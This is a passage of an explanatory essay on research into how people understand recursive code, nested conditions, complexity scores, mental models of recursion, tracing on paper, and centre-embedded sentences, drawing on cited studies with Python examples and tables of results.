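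People also took much longer to understand the recursive version than the loop (p = 0.003). The variable names in the loop were slightly more informative, but Baron and Feitelson doubt this could explain such a large difference. The loop explicitly changes one pointer after another, and readers don't have to track what happens as recursive calls return.

Baron and Feitelson compared different forms of recursion in their 2024 experiment with 139 participants, to test whether the work after the recursive call made the reversal above hard to understand. In a tail-recursive version, each call reverses one pointer and then passes on the rest of the list. People understood this version much faster than the one above. But when the functions used Python's built-in lists, which need no pointers, people understood the version with work after the call faster, presumably because that work was much simpler.

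So the complexity of the remaining work seems to matter. A single addition or multiplication, as in `factorial`, causes little trouble, while several lines that change a data structure cause a lot. The groups were small (22 to 33 people for each version of the reversal), and Baron and Feitelson give no significance tests for these comparisons.

### Accumulating variables

If work after the call makes recursion harder to read, one possible remedy is to rewrite functions so that none remains, usually by adding an accumulating variable such as `acc` in `total_tail`. The two functions below, adapted from the 2024 experiment, count how often `x` occurs in a list. `items[1:]` is the list without its first item.

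```python
def count(items, x):
    if len(items) == 0:
        return 0
    return (1 if items[0] == x else 0) + count(items[1:], x)

def count_tail(items, x, w=0):
    if len(items) == 0:
        return w
    found = 1 if items[0] == x else 0
    return count_tail(items[1:], x, w + found)
```

The first function counts the fours in the list 4, 7, 4 by building up 1 + (0 + (1 + 0)) and adding as the calls return. The second passes the count so far in `w`, which goes from 0 to 1, 1 and then 2, and the base case returns the 2.

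People made about three times as many errors with the tail-recursive versions and took slightly longer to understand them. About 20% of the 26 people who read a tail-recursive version got it wrong (roughly five people), compared with about two of the 30 who read the other form. A difference of three people could well be due to chance.

Still, an accumulating variable might confuse readers for two reasons. The base case of `count` returns 0, the right answer for an empty list, but the base case of `count_tail` returns `w`, whose value a reader can't know without looking at the other calls. The inner calls of `count_tail` are also harder to describe. `count(items[1:], x)` counts the occurrences in the rest of the list, whereas the inner call of `count_tail` returns that number plus whatever `w` already contains.

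Baron and Feitelson tested the first of these difficulties by leaving the base case blank. They told participants what the function was supposed to do, such as find the length of a list, and asked them to fill in the missing value. People took longer and made more mistakes when the function used an accumulating variable. A likely mistake is to return 0 for the empty list out of habit, which would discard the count.

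Another comparison used two tail-recursive versions of a function that checks whether every element of a list is a number. People took longer to understand the version with an accumulating variable, but were equally accurate with both. Some of the extra time may have another cause, because the version without the variable stops at the first element that isn't a number, while the other always goes through the whole list.

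Endres and colleagues also found no benefit from tail recursion. Their students scored 46% on both the ordinary and tail-recursive versions of the sum of digits. On the variation on Fibonacci, they scored 54% on the ordinary version and 47% on the tail-recursive one, which needs a helper function with four inputs. The ordinary version makes two recursive calls, but an input of 3 leads to only five calls in all, so the students had little to gain from avoiding them.

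Blasius's students, by contrast, coped well with tail recursion even at depth 6, but they only had to trace the functions. Baron and Feitelson asked participants to describe functions, which also requires working out what the accumulating variable means.

Breaking up a dense line did not help either. Some versions of the counting functions put the comparison in a separate variable, like `found` above, and others included it in the recursive call. The extra variable made no difference for about half the participants, and the rest took longer or made more mistakes with it. Baron and Feitelson think the function was too simple to need the variable, and that such variables may still help in harder cases.

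### Nested conditions and indentation

Nested conditions differ from recursion in that all their levels are visible in the text. This function decides whether a customer gets a refund:

```python
def refund(paid, returned, days):
    if paid:
        if returned:
            if days <= 30:
                return True
    return False
```

A reader who reaches `return True` has to remember the three conditions that led there. The following version gives the same answers without nesting:

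```python
def refund_flat(paid, returned, days):
    if not paid: return False
    if not returned: return False
    if days > 30: return False
    return True
```

Each line here deals with one reason for refusal, and the reader can move on once that reason is settled. *An Empirical Study Assessing Source Code Readability in Comprehension* (Johnson, Lubo and colleagues, 2019) tested whether reducing nesting helps, using an online experiment with 275 participants and 32 Java methods. With less nesting, people understood the code faster and were more confident that they had understood it. The results also suggest they were better at finding bugs.

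Nesting can also be the easier option, depending on the alternative. In the early 1970s, programmers often wrote conditions with jumps, which send the computer to a labelled line elsewhere in the program. Sime, Green and Guest (1973), in *Psychological Evaluation of Two Conditional Constructions Used in Computer Languages*, found that people with no programming experience did better at writing small programs with nested conditions than with jumps. Nesting keeps instructions next to the test that controls them, whereas a jump can lead anywhere in the program. The study tested writing, though, so its result may not apply to reading.

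For shallow nesting, the difference may be too small to notice. Expert programmers prefer to join two conditions with "and" instead of nesting one inside the other. Kopta and Anderson describe an earlier study in which many students knew this, but some still found nesting more readable, and the students understood both versions similarly well. An experiment can't show which version is harder when nearly everyone understands both. Kopta and Anderson proposed repeating the study with students at an earlier stage.

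Indentation makes the levels of nested code easy to see. Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues (2023) tested its effect in *Indentation in Source Code*, a randomised trial with ten students and ten professional developers. Participants took 179% longer on average to work out the result of Java code with nested conditions when the code was not indented.

*Indentation* (Bauer, Siegmund and colleagues, 2019) reported no significant effect of indenting code in an experiment with 22 participants. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement between studies. When a condition is false, readers can skip everything inside it, and indentation shows them where to continue. Without indentation, they have to match brackets to find the end of the block. Indentation will therefore help little in code that gives readers few opportunities to skip. Hanenberg's group studied this skipping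 more closely in a follow-up trial with automatically generated conditions. Indentation can't help in the same way with a recursive function, because the function's text shows only one level of the recursion.

Database queries can also be nested, with one query inside another. In *A Quantitative Study of the Relative Difficulty for Novices of Writing Seven Different Types of SQL Queries*, Ahadi, Prior and colleagues (2015) analysed eight years of test results from almost a thousand students. Nested queries were among the hardest to write, especially those in which the inner query refers to the current row of the outer one. But students had even more trouble with self-joins, which combine a table with itself and need no nesting. To write a self-join, a student has to distinguish two copies of the same table under different names, much as someone tracing a recursive function has to distinguish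 several copies of `n`.

### Scoring code for difficulty

Many programming teams use automatic scores to find code that is likely to be hard to read. The oldest well-known score, Thomas McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, counts the decisions in a function and adds 1. Both versions of the refund function score 4, since each contains three conditions.

G. Ann Campbell of the software company SonarSource designed Cognitive Complexity to take nesting into account. Each `if` or loop adds 1, plus 1 for every level of nesting around it. The three conditions in `refund` add 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 6. In `refund_flat` each adds 1, for a total of 3. A chain of conditions joined by "and" adds 1 however long it is, so a one-line version, `return paid and returned and days <= 30`, scores 1.

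The score therefore rates a condition at the third level as three times as hard as one at the top. Nobody derived these weights from measurements of readers, so the totals need to be checked against people's performance. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) did this by combining about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code from earlier experiments. People took longer to understand code with higher scores and rated it as harder, but the results for the correctness of their answers were mixed.

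A complexity score can match reading times simply because longer code tends to contain more conditions. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the "Cognitive Complexity" Measure as a Predictor of Code Understandability*, Lavazza, Abualkishik and colleagues (2023) compared Cognitive Complexity with older measures, including length. It predicted understanding about as well as the older measures, but no better. This suggests that its extra points for nesting add little when a team compares functions that also differ in length, names and purpose. Nesting may still make code harder to read, since Johnson and colleagues found an effect when they changed it deliberately.

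Cognitive Complexity is much cruder for recursion. A function that calls itself gets one extra point, regardless of how many calls it makes or what it does with their results. `factorial` and `fib` both score 2, one for the condition and one for the recursion, although the number of calls grows far faster in `fib`. `count` and `count_tail` both score 3. In `reverse`, the two lines after the recursive call add nothing to the score, even though seven people seem to have misunderstood the function because they skipped those lines.

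## Mental models of recursion and the help that paper gives

The seven people who seem to have skipped the last lines of `reverse` may have had too much to remember, or they may have thought that a function finishes once it reaches its base case. Either would lead to the same wrong answer. Pen and paper would help with the first problem but not the second, because someone with a wrong idea of how recursion works will write down a wrong trace.

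Researchers call the idea a person uses to predict what the computer will do, whether right or wrong, a mental model.

### The loop model and the copies model

In 1983, Hank Kahney compared novices' and experts' mental models of recursion. According to *Evaluating the Tracing of Recursion in the Substitution Notional Machine* (Tunnell Wilson, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2018), he showed students several proposed solutions to a problem and asked which would work. Kahney expected experts to have the copies model and novices a loop model, and later studies mostly supported this. In a 2000 summary of the research, George lists the loop model as the most prominent of several inadequate models among novices.

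In the loop model, a recursive call sends the computer back to the top of the function with a new value of `n`. Only one copy of the function is ever at work, so no call waits and there is nothing to return to. This function shows when the difference matters:

```python
def show(n):
    if n > 0:
        print(n)
        show(n - 1)
        print(n)
```

Without its last line, `show(3)` prints 3, 2, 1 under either model. With the last line, the predictions differ:

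| | Copies model | Loop model | Copies that share one `n` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed on the way down | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Printed on the way back | 1, 2, 3 | nothing | 0, 0, 0 |

Only the copies model gives the right output, because each call prints its own `n` again after the inner call returns. A reader with the loop model jumps back to the top before reaching the last line, and thinks the program ends when `n` is 0. The last column shows what a reader would predict if they knew that the calls return but thought they all used the same variable, which has fallen to 0 by then.

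Functions that return a number can hide a wrong model. Someone who thinks of `total(3)` as a loop may add up the values of `n` as they go, 3 + 2 + 1 + 0, and get 6, which is correct. The same shortcut works for `factorial`, because the order of additions or multiplications makes no difference to the result. It fails for subtraction:

```python
def alternate(n):
    return 0 if n == 0 else n - alternate(n - 1)
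```

Here `alternate(3)` is 3 − (2 − (1 − 0)), which is 2, but someone who subtracts as they go gets 3 − 2 − 1 − 0 = 0. The usual classroom examples, the sum and the factorial, are therefore poor tests of whether a student has the right model unless the teacher also looks at the working.

Nzemeke, Begum and Wood (2025), in *Understanding Difficulties of Recursive Algorithm Comprehension*, collected evidence that fits the loop model well. They randomly assigned 41 English pupils aged 14 to 18 to trace either two recursive algorithms or loops that did the same jobs. One of the recursive algorithms prints a number after each recursive call, as the last line of `show` does. The other is tail-recursive, so someone with the loop model would still trace it correctly.

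The pupils did significantly worse on the algorithm that prints after the recursive call than on the equivalent loop (p = 0.003). Their results on the tail-recursive algorithm did not differ significantly from those on its equivalent loop (p = 0.28). Because there was only one algorithm of each kind, something else about the harder one might have caused the trouble. This is less likely, though, because pupils found the two loops about equally difficult.

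Some pupils described recursion as a loop that continues until a condition is false. Another recalled thinking that the variables "were overwritten", which is the mistake in the last column of the table.

Learners can also keep the loop model after a clear demonstration that it is wrong. Kurland and Pea (1983), in *Children's Mental Models of Recursive Logo Programs*, worked with children who had a year's experience of Logo, a language whose commands steer a "turtle" that draws on the screen. The children thought aloud about what recursive programs did, then worked through them by hand and predicted the drawings. When a drawing did not match the prediction, Kurland and Pea asked the child to explain why, but many of the children still kept to a looping model.

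An example makes this less surprising. Suppose `show` drew a line wherever it now prints a number. A child with the loop model would expect three lines and see six. The child would know the prediction was wrong, but couldn't tell from the finished drawing that three calls had been waiting.

### Stopping at the base case, and other models

*Mental Models of Recursion* (Götschi, Sanders and Galpin, 2003) started a larger catalogue of these models at the University of the Witwatersrand. *Mental Models of Recursion Revisited* describes the method. The researchers checked each exam trace for the active flow, the base case and the passive flow, and inferred the student's model from which of these it showed.

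They found the copies and looping models again, along with two others from Kahney's work. In the "magic" model, students recognise the form of recursive code without knowing how it runs. The "odd" model covers assorted misunderstandings. The researchers added four models of their own, including the active model, in which the student follows the calls down to the base case but leaves out the return, and the algebraic model, in which the student treats the program as an algebra problem. Only the copies model is correct for every recursive function.

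Stopping at the base case is an error that is easy to miss because it sometimes gives the right answer. A student who takes the base case's value as the final result gets 0 instead of 6 for `total(3)`, but gets the correct answer of 6 for `total_tail(3, 0)` because the accumulating variable contains the whole sum by the base case.

A poster from the same university, *Students' mental models of recursion at Wits*, reports the opposite habit. Some students assumed that the function would somehow reach its base case, and used the definition to build up from there. For `fib(5)`, they would start with 0 and 1 and compute 1, 2, 3 and 5, which takes four additions instead of 15 calls. This finds a value efficiently, but it can't be used to work out the order in which `show` prints its numbers. The students may have picked up the habit from a tutorial exercise that asked them to work out a recurrence,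 a formula that defines each value from earlier ones.

If an exercise can give students a mental model of recursion, teaching should be able to improve that model. *Mental Models of Recursion Revisited* reports that more students developed the copies model between 2003 and 2005, after changes to the course. The study compared successive years of students rather than randomly assigned groups, so differences between the students may have contributed to the increase.

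A written trace may also fail to show which model a student has. A student who understands that `total` adds on the way back may not write the additions down, and would then seem to have the active model. Colleen Lewis had students talk through recursive problems and identified four models among those who traced them correctly. Tunnell Wilson and colleagues used her questions in written quizzes and did not observe the same four models. They suspect the difference in format may be the reason.

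### Tracing by substitution

A notional machine is a simplified account of how a computer runs a program, which students can use to trace code. Most courses use one with a call stack and a separate record of each variable. Tunnell Wilson and colleagues studied a less common one based on substitution, which students know from school algebra. The tracer works out the inputs of a call, then replaces the call with the body of the function, writing the actual value wherever the input's name appears. Here is `total(3)`:

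```
total(3)
3 + total(2)
3 + (2 + total(1))
3 + (2 + (1 + total(0)))
3 + (2 + (1 + 0))
3 + (2 + 1)
3 + 3
6
```

Each line contains everything that remains to be done, so the tracer can ignore the lines above it. The pending numbers to the left of the call serve as the call stack, though students don't need to know what a call stack is. The name `n` also no longer appears, so tracers can't confuse its values on different levels.

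Tunnell Wilson and colleagues tested the method in a summer course that one of them taught at a selective private university in the US. The 19 students ranged from high-school pupils to adults starting a master's degree in data science. Over several weeks, the students took five quizzes on paper, the first four in Pyret, a teaching language similar to Python.

The first quiz included a question much like this one, in which the students had to explain what happens when a program evaluates `f(2)`:

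```python
def f(x):
    return 3 + g(5)
def g(y):
    return x + y
```

Substitution turns `f(2)` into `3 + g(5)` and then `3 + (x + 5)`. Nothing gives `x` a value inside `g`, so the program stops with an error. Nine of the 18 students who took the quiz missed this and used the value of `x` from `f`, which would give 10 with these numbers. The other nine recognised that there was an error, though two of them thought the error was that `g` did not exist.

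Limited memory is unlikely to explain this mistake, because the program is tiny and the students were working on paper. They seem to have thought that a function can access the variables of whichever function called it, and earlier studies found professional programmers making the same mistake. In a recursive function, a similar belief could lead someone to use the value of `n` from one call in another.

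Yet the same students did well when they had a value to substitute. In the second quiz, two functions used the same name for their inputs, and all but one or two students traced them correctly. The quiz also included the Collatz function, although the course had not yet introduced recursion. The function stops at 1. Otherwise, it calls itself on n/2 if n is even and on 3n + 1 if n is odd. Starting from 3, it calls itself on 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody knows whether every starting number leads to 1, but students don't need to know that to trace the calls from a single number.

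Thirteen of the 18 students traced the recursive function correctly, and several asked about the unfamiliar pattern afterwards. Of the other five, three stopped at the recursive call and two gave the function's input as its result.

Tunnell Wilson and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of tracing recursion may need rethinking. Their result with the Collatz function is striking, but the function, as they describe it, leaves nothing to do after the recursive call, so someone with the loop model would trace it correctly too. A function in the third quiz, which multiplies the numbers in a list, is better evidence for their conclusion. It leaves one multiplication waiting at every level, and 17 of 18 students traced it correctly. The researchers checked the individual steps as well as the answers, so a wrong model was less likely to go unnoticed.

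A few errors came from taking the comparison with algebra too far. Two students turned `h(5) + h(4)` into `h(9)`. If `h` squares its input, the sum is 25 + 16 = 41, while `h(9)` is 81.

### What paper costs

Substitution relieves the tracer's memory because the tracer copies all the waiting work onto every new line. If we count each number or unfinished call as one term, the trace of `total(3)` above has 20 terms. A trace of `total(n)` has (n + 1)(n + 2) terms, so `total(10)` takes 132. The amount of writing therefore grows roughly with the square of the depth, while the number of calls grows in proportion to the depth.

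Tree recursion also makes the lines more complicated, because one line can contain several unfinished calls. In the fourth quiz, the students had to find the height of a tree, which is one more than the height of its taller branch. Ten of 15 got the right answer, but only one wrote a complete trace without a mistake. Most of the others made copying errors or judged the height of a smaller branch by eye. Many of those with wrong answers had lost a "+ 1" while copying.

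Losing a "+ 1" on paper has much the same effect on the answer as forgetting it when working mentally, but a teacher can find the line where it disappeared, and so can a student who checks.

The students also took shortcuts to write less. Some evaluated a call elsewhere on the page and inserted the result afterwards, and most expanded both branches of a tree at once. These shortcuts are sensible, but they require students to remember some of what the full method puts on paper.

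Substitution works only while a name keeps its value, so it can't handle `reverse`, which changes the pointers of existing records. Someone tracing such a program has to keep a separate list of current values and update it.

When the course moved on to Python, the students learned a method of this kind, in which they added variables to a dictionary and removed them. They then used it to trace a loop and a tree-recursive function. Seven of the 19 got both at least mostly right. Another six understood the loop reasonably well but got no further than the first call of the recursive function, if they attempted it at all. The students were using the method for the first time but had practised substitution for weeks, so these results do not show which method is better.

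### Diagrams and visualisations

A tree diagram avoids most of the copying. A teaching page from Eastern Michigan University, *Recursion – Watching It Work*, describes one called an activation tree. The tracer adds an entry for each call when it starts, and notes its inputs, its result and the place to return to. If a function contains two recursive calls, the tracer numbers them. For `fib(3)`, the finished tree could look like this:

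```
fib(3) = 2
    1: fib(2) = 1
        1: fib(1) = 1
        2: fib(0) = 0
    2: fib(1) = 1
```

Each call appears once, so `fib(5)` takes 15 entries. An entry without a result belongs to a call that is still open. The numbers show whether a level is on its first or second call, so the tracer doesn't have to remember.

The tracer still needs the copies model to draw the tree correctly. George investigated whether novices who were helped to acquire that model could use it to evaluate recursive algorithms, and he emphasises the importance of graphical representations. Students can have the model and still fail to apply it. Those who lost a "+ 1" in the height function apparently knew that an addition was pending, since they had copied it correctly on earlier lines.

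A visualisation tool removes the need to apply a mental model, because the computer runs the program and displays what happened. *GazePrinter* (Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled experiment in which Cornelissen's group asked 34 programmers, none of them novices, to understand Checkstyle, a Java program of 59,000 lines. Those who had a tool for visualising its execution finished significantly faster and gave more correct answers.

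That is good evidence that displaying the execution can help experienced people navigate a large program, but much weaker evidence about a short recursive function. In a program of 59,000 lines, much of the work is finding out which parts run, while the reader of `fib` can see all the code and has to keep track of its separate calls.

Many tools step through a program line by line. In *CrossCode*, Hayatpur, Wigdor and Xia (2023) point out that this helps with questions such as the value of `x` at line 5, but much less with how a sorting method gradually puts a list in order, which the user has to piece together from many small steps. The researchers also examined diagrams and animations from textbooks, articles and videos to find out how people explain programs to one another. Their designers usually combined small operations into larger steps, left out repetitions and gave an overview, such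 as a tree of calls for a recursive function.

CrossCode automatically groups the steps of a loop or function call into a single step, which the user can open to see the steps inside. Six expert programmers tried it and had a better sense of where they were in the execution than with Python Tutor, a popular line-by-line tool. The study was exploratory, so it is better evidence of what programmers like than of how much the tool improves their understanding of code.

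### People who have never programmed

Novices may get the loop model from their programming lessons, since many courses teach loops before recursion. Khemlani, Mackiewicz and colleagues studied people who had never programmed in *Kinematic mental simulations in abduction and deduction* (2013), using a toy railway on a computer screen. A train stands on the left track, and the task is to get its cars onto the right track in a given order. Cars can move from the left track to either the right track or a siding, and from the siding back to the left track.

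As with the call stack, the last item to enter the siding is the first to leave. To reverse the train ABCD, the solver moves B, C and D to the siding and then A to the right track. The solver then moves B back to the left track and on to the right track, and does the same with C and then D. The cars on the right track are now in the order DCBA.

The experiments tested a theory that Philip Johnson-Laird, one of the researchers, had developed over several decades. In this theory, "mental model" has the narrower meaning of a simulation of a particular situation, in which events unfold in the same order as in the world. To devise a procedure, people first solve a few examples, then look for a group of moves that repeats and for the condition that ends the repetition. Finally, they test the procedure by imagining it applied to a new train. The researchers also wrote a computer program, mAbducer,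 that goes through these stages.

Twenty Princeton undergraduates solved puzzles in which they rearranged a train of four cars by moving the cars on a screen. They made very few errors across all 24 possible orders. All of them used more moves than necessary at least once, often by moving a single car when they could have moved two together. They took more moves and more time when the shortest solution had more moves or involved moving more cars.

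Another 20 students had to devise general procedures. After some practice, they typed their instructions in everyday language and were no longer allowed to use the railway or take notes. Their procedures were correct 92% of the time for trains of eight cars and 52% of the time for trains of any length, where some form of repetition is needed. Khemlani and colleagues had doubted whether people without training could devise such procedures.

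The researchers then tested whether people could predict a procedure's result. They gave 54 psychology students in Warsaw written descriptions of procedures and asked where each car of a six-car train would end up. The students were not allowed to write anything down before answering. All the descriptions had the same number of words in Polish, so differences in length could not explain the results.

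| Task | Example | Fewest moves for six cars | Correct procedures devised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | ABCDEF → FEDCBA | 12 | 90% | 41% |
| Palindrome | ABCCBA → AABBCC | 6 | 70% | 35% |
| Parity sort | ABCDEF → ACEBDF | 7 | 63% | 32% |
| Faro shuffle | ACEBDF → ABCDEF | 9 | not tested | 23% |

The figures for devising a procedure average 74%, well above the 52% for trains of any length, so they apparently combine results for eight-car trains and trains of any length. Nearly everyone succeeded with eight cars on every task, so most of the difference between the tasks must come from trains of any length.

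The figures for predictions are, if anything, too high, because they leave out 11 students who never gave a complete answer. If we count those students as wrong, the success rate falls from 41% to about 33% for reversals and from 23% to about 18% for faro shuffles.

So people were apparently better at devising a procedure than at predicting the result of someone else's. Differences in the conditions may explain part of the gap. The experiments took place in different countries, and the people who devised procedures could see what they had typed so far, while those making predictions had to remember the positions of six cars. The judges also accepted instructions such as "repeat until the pattern is reached", which leave the reader to work out some of the details.

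The number of moves did not explain which tasks were hard, since reversal takes the most moves but was the easiest task to devise and to predict. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does a given job, matched the difficulty better. No general method can calculate it, so the researchers used the length of the Lisp programs that mAbducer wrote. Longer programs went with lower accuracy in both experiments.

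This seems to conflict with Blasius's results, where accuracy fell as the number of calls rose, but a long computation is apparently manageable if a short rule is enough to continue it. The moves in a reversal are nearly all alike. Once someone has brought B back from the siding and sent it to the right, they do the same with each of the other cars. In a faro shuffle, the number of cars in a move changes from one repetition to the next, so the solver has to keep track of more than the train's current position.

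Four tasks are too few to show that program length is the right measure. Any measure that ranks the tasks in the same order would fit the accuracy figures equally well, including a simple judgement of how irregular the moves are.

Every correct procedure for trains of any length used a loop. Of these procedures, 82% repeated the moves while some condition held, such as cars remaining on the siding, and the other 18% repeated them a set number of times. The theory predicts this preference because someone who imagines the train can see when the siding is empty, but has to calculate that reversing n cars takes n − 1 repetitions.

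Nobody had taught these students to program, so lessons on loops can't explain why they described repetition this way. Novices may therefore already have something like the loop model when they meet their first recursive function. They can also handle a stack, at least when it is a railway siding and they can see the cars.

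## Nested sentences, patterns and beliefs

Readers and listeners need a stack too, because they may have to hold the first part of a clause in memory until they reach the rest. If people who have never programmed also lose track of nested sentences after two or three levels, programming can't be the cause of the limit.

### Clauses inside clauses

In centre-embedding, a clause sits in the middle of another clause of the same kind, so the outer one has to wait. Each of these sentences has one more level than the sentence before it:

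```
The report vanished.
The report that the editor wanted vanished.
The report that the editor that the owner hired wanted vanished.
The report that the editor that the owner that the bank trusted hired wanted vanished.
```

Readers generally manage the second sentence, struggle with the third and give up on the fourth. At the word "bank", four nouns still have no verb. The verbs then come in reverse order, just as the calls to `factorial` return in reverse order. "Trusted" goes with the bank, "hired" with the owner, "wanted" with the editor and "vanished" with the report.

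The same fifteen words also make an easy sentence: "The bank trusted the owner that hired the editor that wanted the report that vanished." Linguists call this structure right-branching because each new clause attaches to the end of the one before. As in tail recursion, no earlier part is left unfinished, so a reader needs to remember only the latest noun to continue. *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) uses matched pairs of this kind, so neither the words nor the length can explain a difference between the two versions.

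In 1964, George Miller and Stephen Isard compared people's memory for the two kinds of sentence. *Sentence comprehension and memory for embedded structure* (Larkin and Burns, 1977) reports that memory fell sharply once a sentence had more than one embedded clause. Other researchers found much the same when they asked people to paraphrase such sentences or judge whether they were acceptable. Teaching people the construction made little difference. Extra time and written aids helped somewhat, as paper helps with tracing.

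Writers rarely go far beyond this point. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 genuine examples from seven European languages. The deepest had three embedded clauses, like the fourth sentence above. He found practically no multiple centre-embedding in speech.

Such counts can't establish a hard limit. Karlsson gives thirteen examples with three embedded clauses, so a third level seems to be eight or nine times rarer than a second. If a fourth level were rarer than a third by the same factor, he could have expected only one or two examples, so finding none wouldn't be surprising.

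Style also affects how deeply writers nest clauses. According to *Multiple final embedding of clauses* (2010), writers avoid going deeper than three to five levels even when each clause comes at the end of the one before it, which should not strain memory. Each further level is about seven times rarer than the previous one. *Constraints on multiple initial embedding of clauses* (2007) puts the limit at two levels for clauses that come at the beginning, where the reader has to wait for the rest of the sentence.

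### Readers who overlook a missing verb

"The report that the editor that the owner hired vanished" is ungrammatical because "the editor" has no verb, but many readers don't notice. The linguist Janet Fodor first pointed this out, and Edward Gibson and James Thomas tested it in 1999. Their readers rated sentences without the middle verb no worse than complete ones. Morten Christiansen and Maryellen MacDonald found that readers preferred the incomplete sentences, even when both versions were the same length.

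In *Short-term forgetting in sentence comprehension* (2010), Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues showed 49 American students sentences such as "The carpenter who the craftsman that the peasant carried hurt supervised the apprentice", one word at a time, with or without "hurt". The students read on faster after the final verb when "hurt" was missing. The incomplete version was also easier when other words separated the verbs, so the confusion of seeing three verbs in a row can't fully explain the effect. A third experiment, which tracked the eye movements of 47 students, gave similar results.

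The students also answered a yes-or-no question after each sentence:

| Experiment | Correct, complete sentence | Correct, middle verb missing |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 58% | 66% |
| Word by word, with the verbs separated | 54% | 63% |
| Eye tracking | 55% | 70% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the students had apparently understood little of the complete sentences. Vasishth and colleagues draw no conclusions from these figures, because the questions were only meant to keep people reading for meaning. The two columns also aren't fully comparable, since some questions about the complete sentences concerned the extra verb.

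The reading times are more informative. A reader who knew that three verbs were due should have slowed down when only two came. These readers seem to have forgotten one of the three without noticing, which resembles the "undetected losses" of Anderson and Jeffries's Lisp students.

### Memory for what is pending

Noam Chomsky and George Miller argued in 1963 that people know a grammar that allows any depth of embedding, but lack the memory to use it beyond a few levels. Linguists call this knowledge competence and its use performance. Similarly, someone can know how to multiply numbers of any length but be unable to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head.

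In 1960, Victor Yngve suggested a mechanism in which a machine produces a sentence from left to right and keeps a list of the parts it has yet to produce. A right-branching sentence keeps the list short, while each level of centre-embedding adds to it. Yngve proposed that people can hold about seven items on this list, in line with Miller's estimate of memory span. But readers already struggle with the third sentence above, which never has more than three verbs pending.

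Larkin and Burns tried to measure the memory problem separately from grammar. They reduced a nested sentence to a list in which the first item belongs with the last, the second with the second last, and so on. Some of the 79 University of Maryland students in the study heard lists of digits, letters followed by digits, or nouns followed by verbs, and had to recall the items in their proper pairs. Others heard complete nested sentences and had to break them into simple ones.

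| Pairs in the list | Embedded clauses this represents | Digits | Letters and digits | Nouns and verbs | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.89 | 1.80 | 1.75 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.26 | 2.07 | 1.47 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.82 | 1.68 | 1.13 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.48 | 1.46 | 1.05 | 1.04 |

The figures are average numbers of correct pairs. Someone who remembers all the items but pairs them at random gets one pair right on average, however long the list is. With two embedded clauses, the students who heard sentences did only slightly better than that.

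The students did about as well with sentences as with bare nouns and verbs, which suggests that the grammar of nested sentences caused no extra trouble. Larkin and Burns conclude that overloaded short-term memory is enough to explain the difficulty. Students mostly forgot the order of the items rather than the items themselves, which resembles the swapped variables in the experiments by Crichton and colleagues.

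Larkin and Burns also emphasise that performance declined smoothly, with no sudden break between one and two embedded clauses. This is true of the digits, but with sentences the share of correct pairs fell from 85% to 42% there, leaving little room for further decline before it reached chance. Deeper lists were also always longer, and Larkin and Burns did not include an experiment in which neighbouring digits formed the pairs, which would have shown how much of the decline came from length.

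People were best at pairing the outermost items, and often tried pairing the two adjacent items in the centre early on. They were worst at the pairs in between. In nested sentences with three verbs, readers also overlook the second verb, which belongs to the pair between the outermost and the innermost.

### Distance and the kind of clause

Depth alone can't explain everything, as *Proof Nets and the Complexity of Processing Center-Embedded Constructions* points out with an example from Gibson and Thomas. The following two sentences both have two embedded clauses, one inside the other:

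```
The rumour that the editor that the owner hired had resigned upset the staff.
The staff that the rumour that the editor had resigned upset hired a lawyer.
```

The first sentence is much easier to understand. Gibson's theories explain this by the distance between words that belong together. In the first, "hired" comes soon after its object, "the editor". In the second, readers have to connect "upset" with "the staff", even though a rumour, an editor and a resignation are mentioned between them.

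Gibson and Thomas applied a similar idea to the missing verb. They assumed that an expected verb becomes harder to remember with every new person or thing that the reader meets in the meantime. At the word "owner" in the third report sentence, the costs are as follows:

| Verb still to come | New nouns since the reader began to expect it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| "hired" | owner | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| "wanted" | editor, owner | 2 + 2 = 4 |
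| "vanished" | not counted | 0 |

Each embedded verb counts twice because the reader has to find its object as well as its subject. The main verb, by assumption, adds nothing to the total. The total of 6 exceeds what memory can hold, so the reader stops expecting the verb that adds the most to it, "wanted".

In Gibson's later theory, readers don't forget the verb but have to work at each verb to link it to earlier words. The work is proportional to the number of new people, things and events introduced since those words. By this count, "hired" takes 3 units of work, "wanted" 7 and "vanished" 5, so leaving out "wanted", the middle verb, saves the most. The English reading times fit both theories.

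Counting new people and things also explains why pronouns make nesting easier. Anne De Roeck and colleagues argued in 1982 that double centre-embedding can be perfectly acceptable, using a sentence about "example-sentences that people that you know produce". "You" introduces nobody new, so it adds nothing to the distance.

An experiment by Stephen Eady and Janet Fodor gives another reason to doubt that depth explains the difficulty. They used sentences with two relative clauses, one inside the other, and separately varied whether each came in the middle or at the end of the clause containing it. According to *A Computational Model of Syntactic Processing*, the sentences were hardest when the inner clause was centre-embedded. The difficulty depended most on whether the links between nouns and their verbs overlapped, so that a reader had to keep one unfinished while making another.

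### Experience with a language

French readers also prefer nested sentences with the middle verb missing. But when Vasishth and colleagues tested German, readers had more difficulty without the verb than with it. This suggests that limited memory is not the only reason people find nested sentences hard, since speakers of every language should then overlook the missing verb.

Gibson's theories don't predict this, since the nouns and distances in the German sentences are much the same. Vasishth and colleagues suggest that German speakers have learned to keep expecting a verb, because German puts the verb at the end of subordinate clauses and readers often have to wait for it. Commas may also have helped, because German requires them around relative clauses and they make it easier to see where a clause ends.

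Later experiments suggest that a difference in memory probably doesn't explain why the two groups of readers differ. In *Cross-Linguistic Differences in Processing Double-Embedded Relative Clauses* (2016), Stefan Frank, Thijs Trompenaars and Vasishth report that Dutch readers, like Germans, did not find incomplete sentences easier than complete ones in their own language, but that Dutch and German readers did in English. People presumably don't have a smaller memory when they read English, although reading a second language may leave less of it free.

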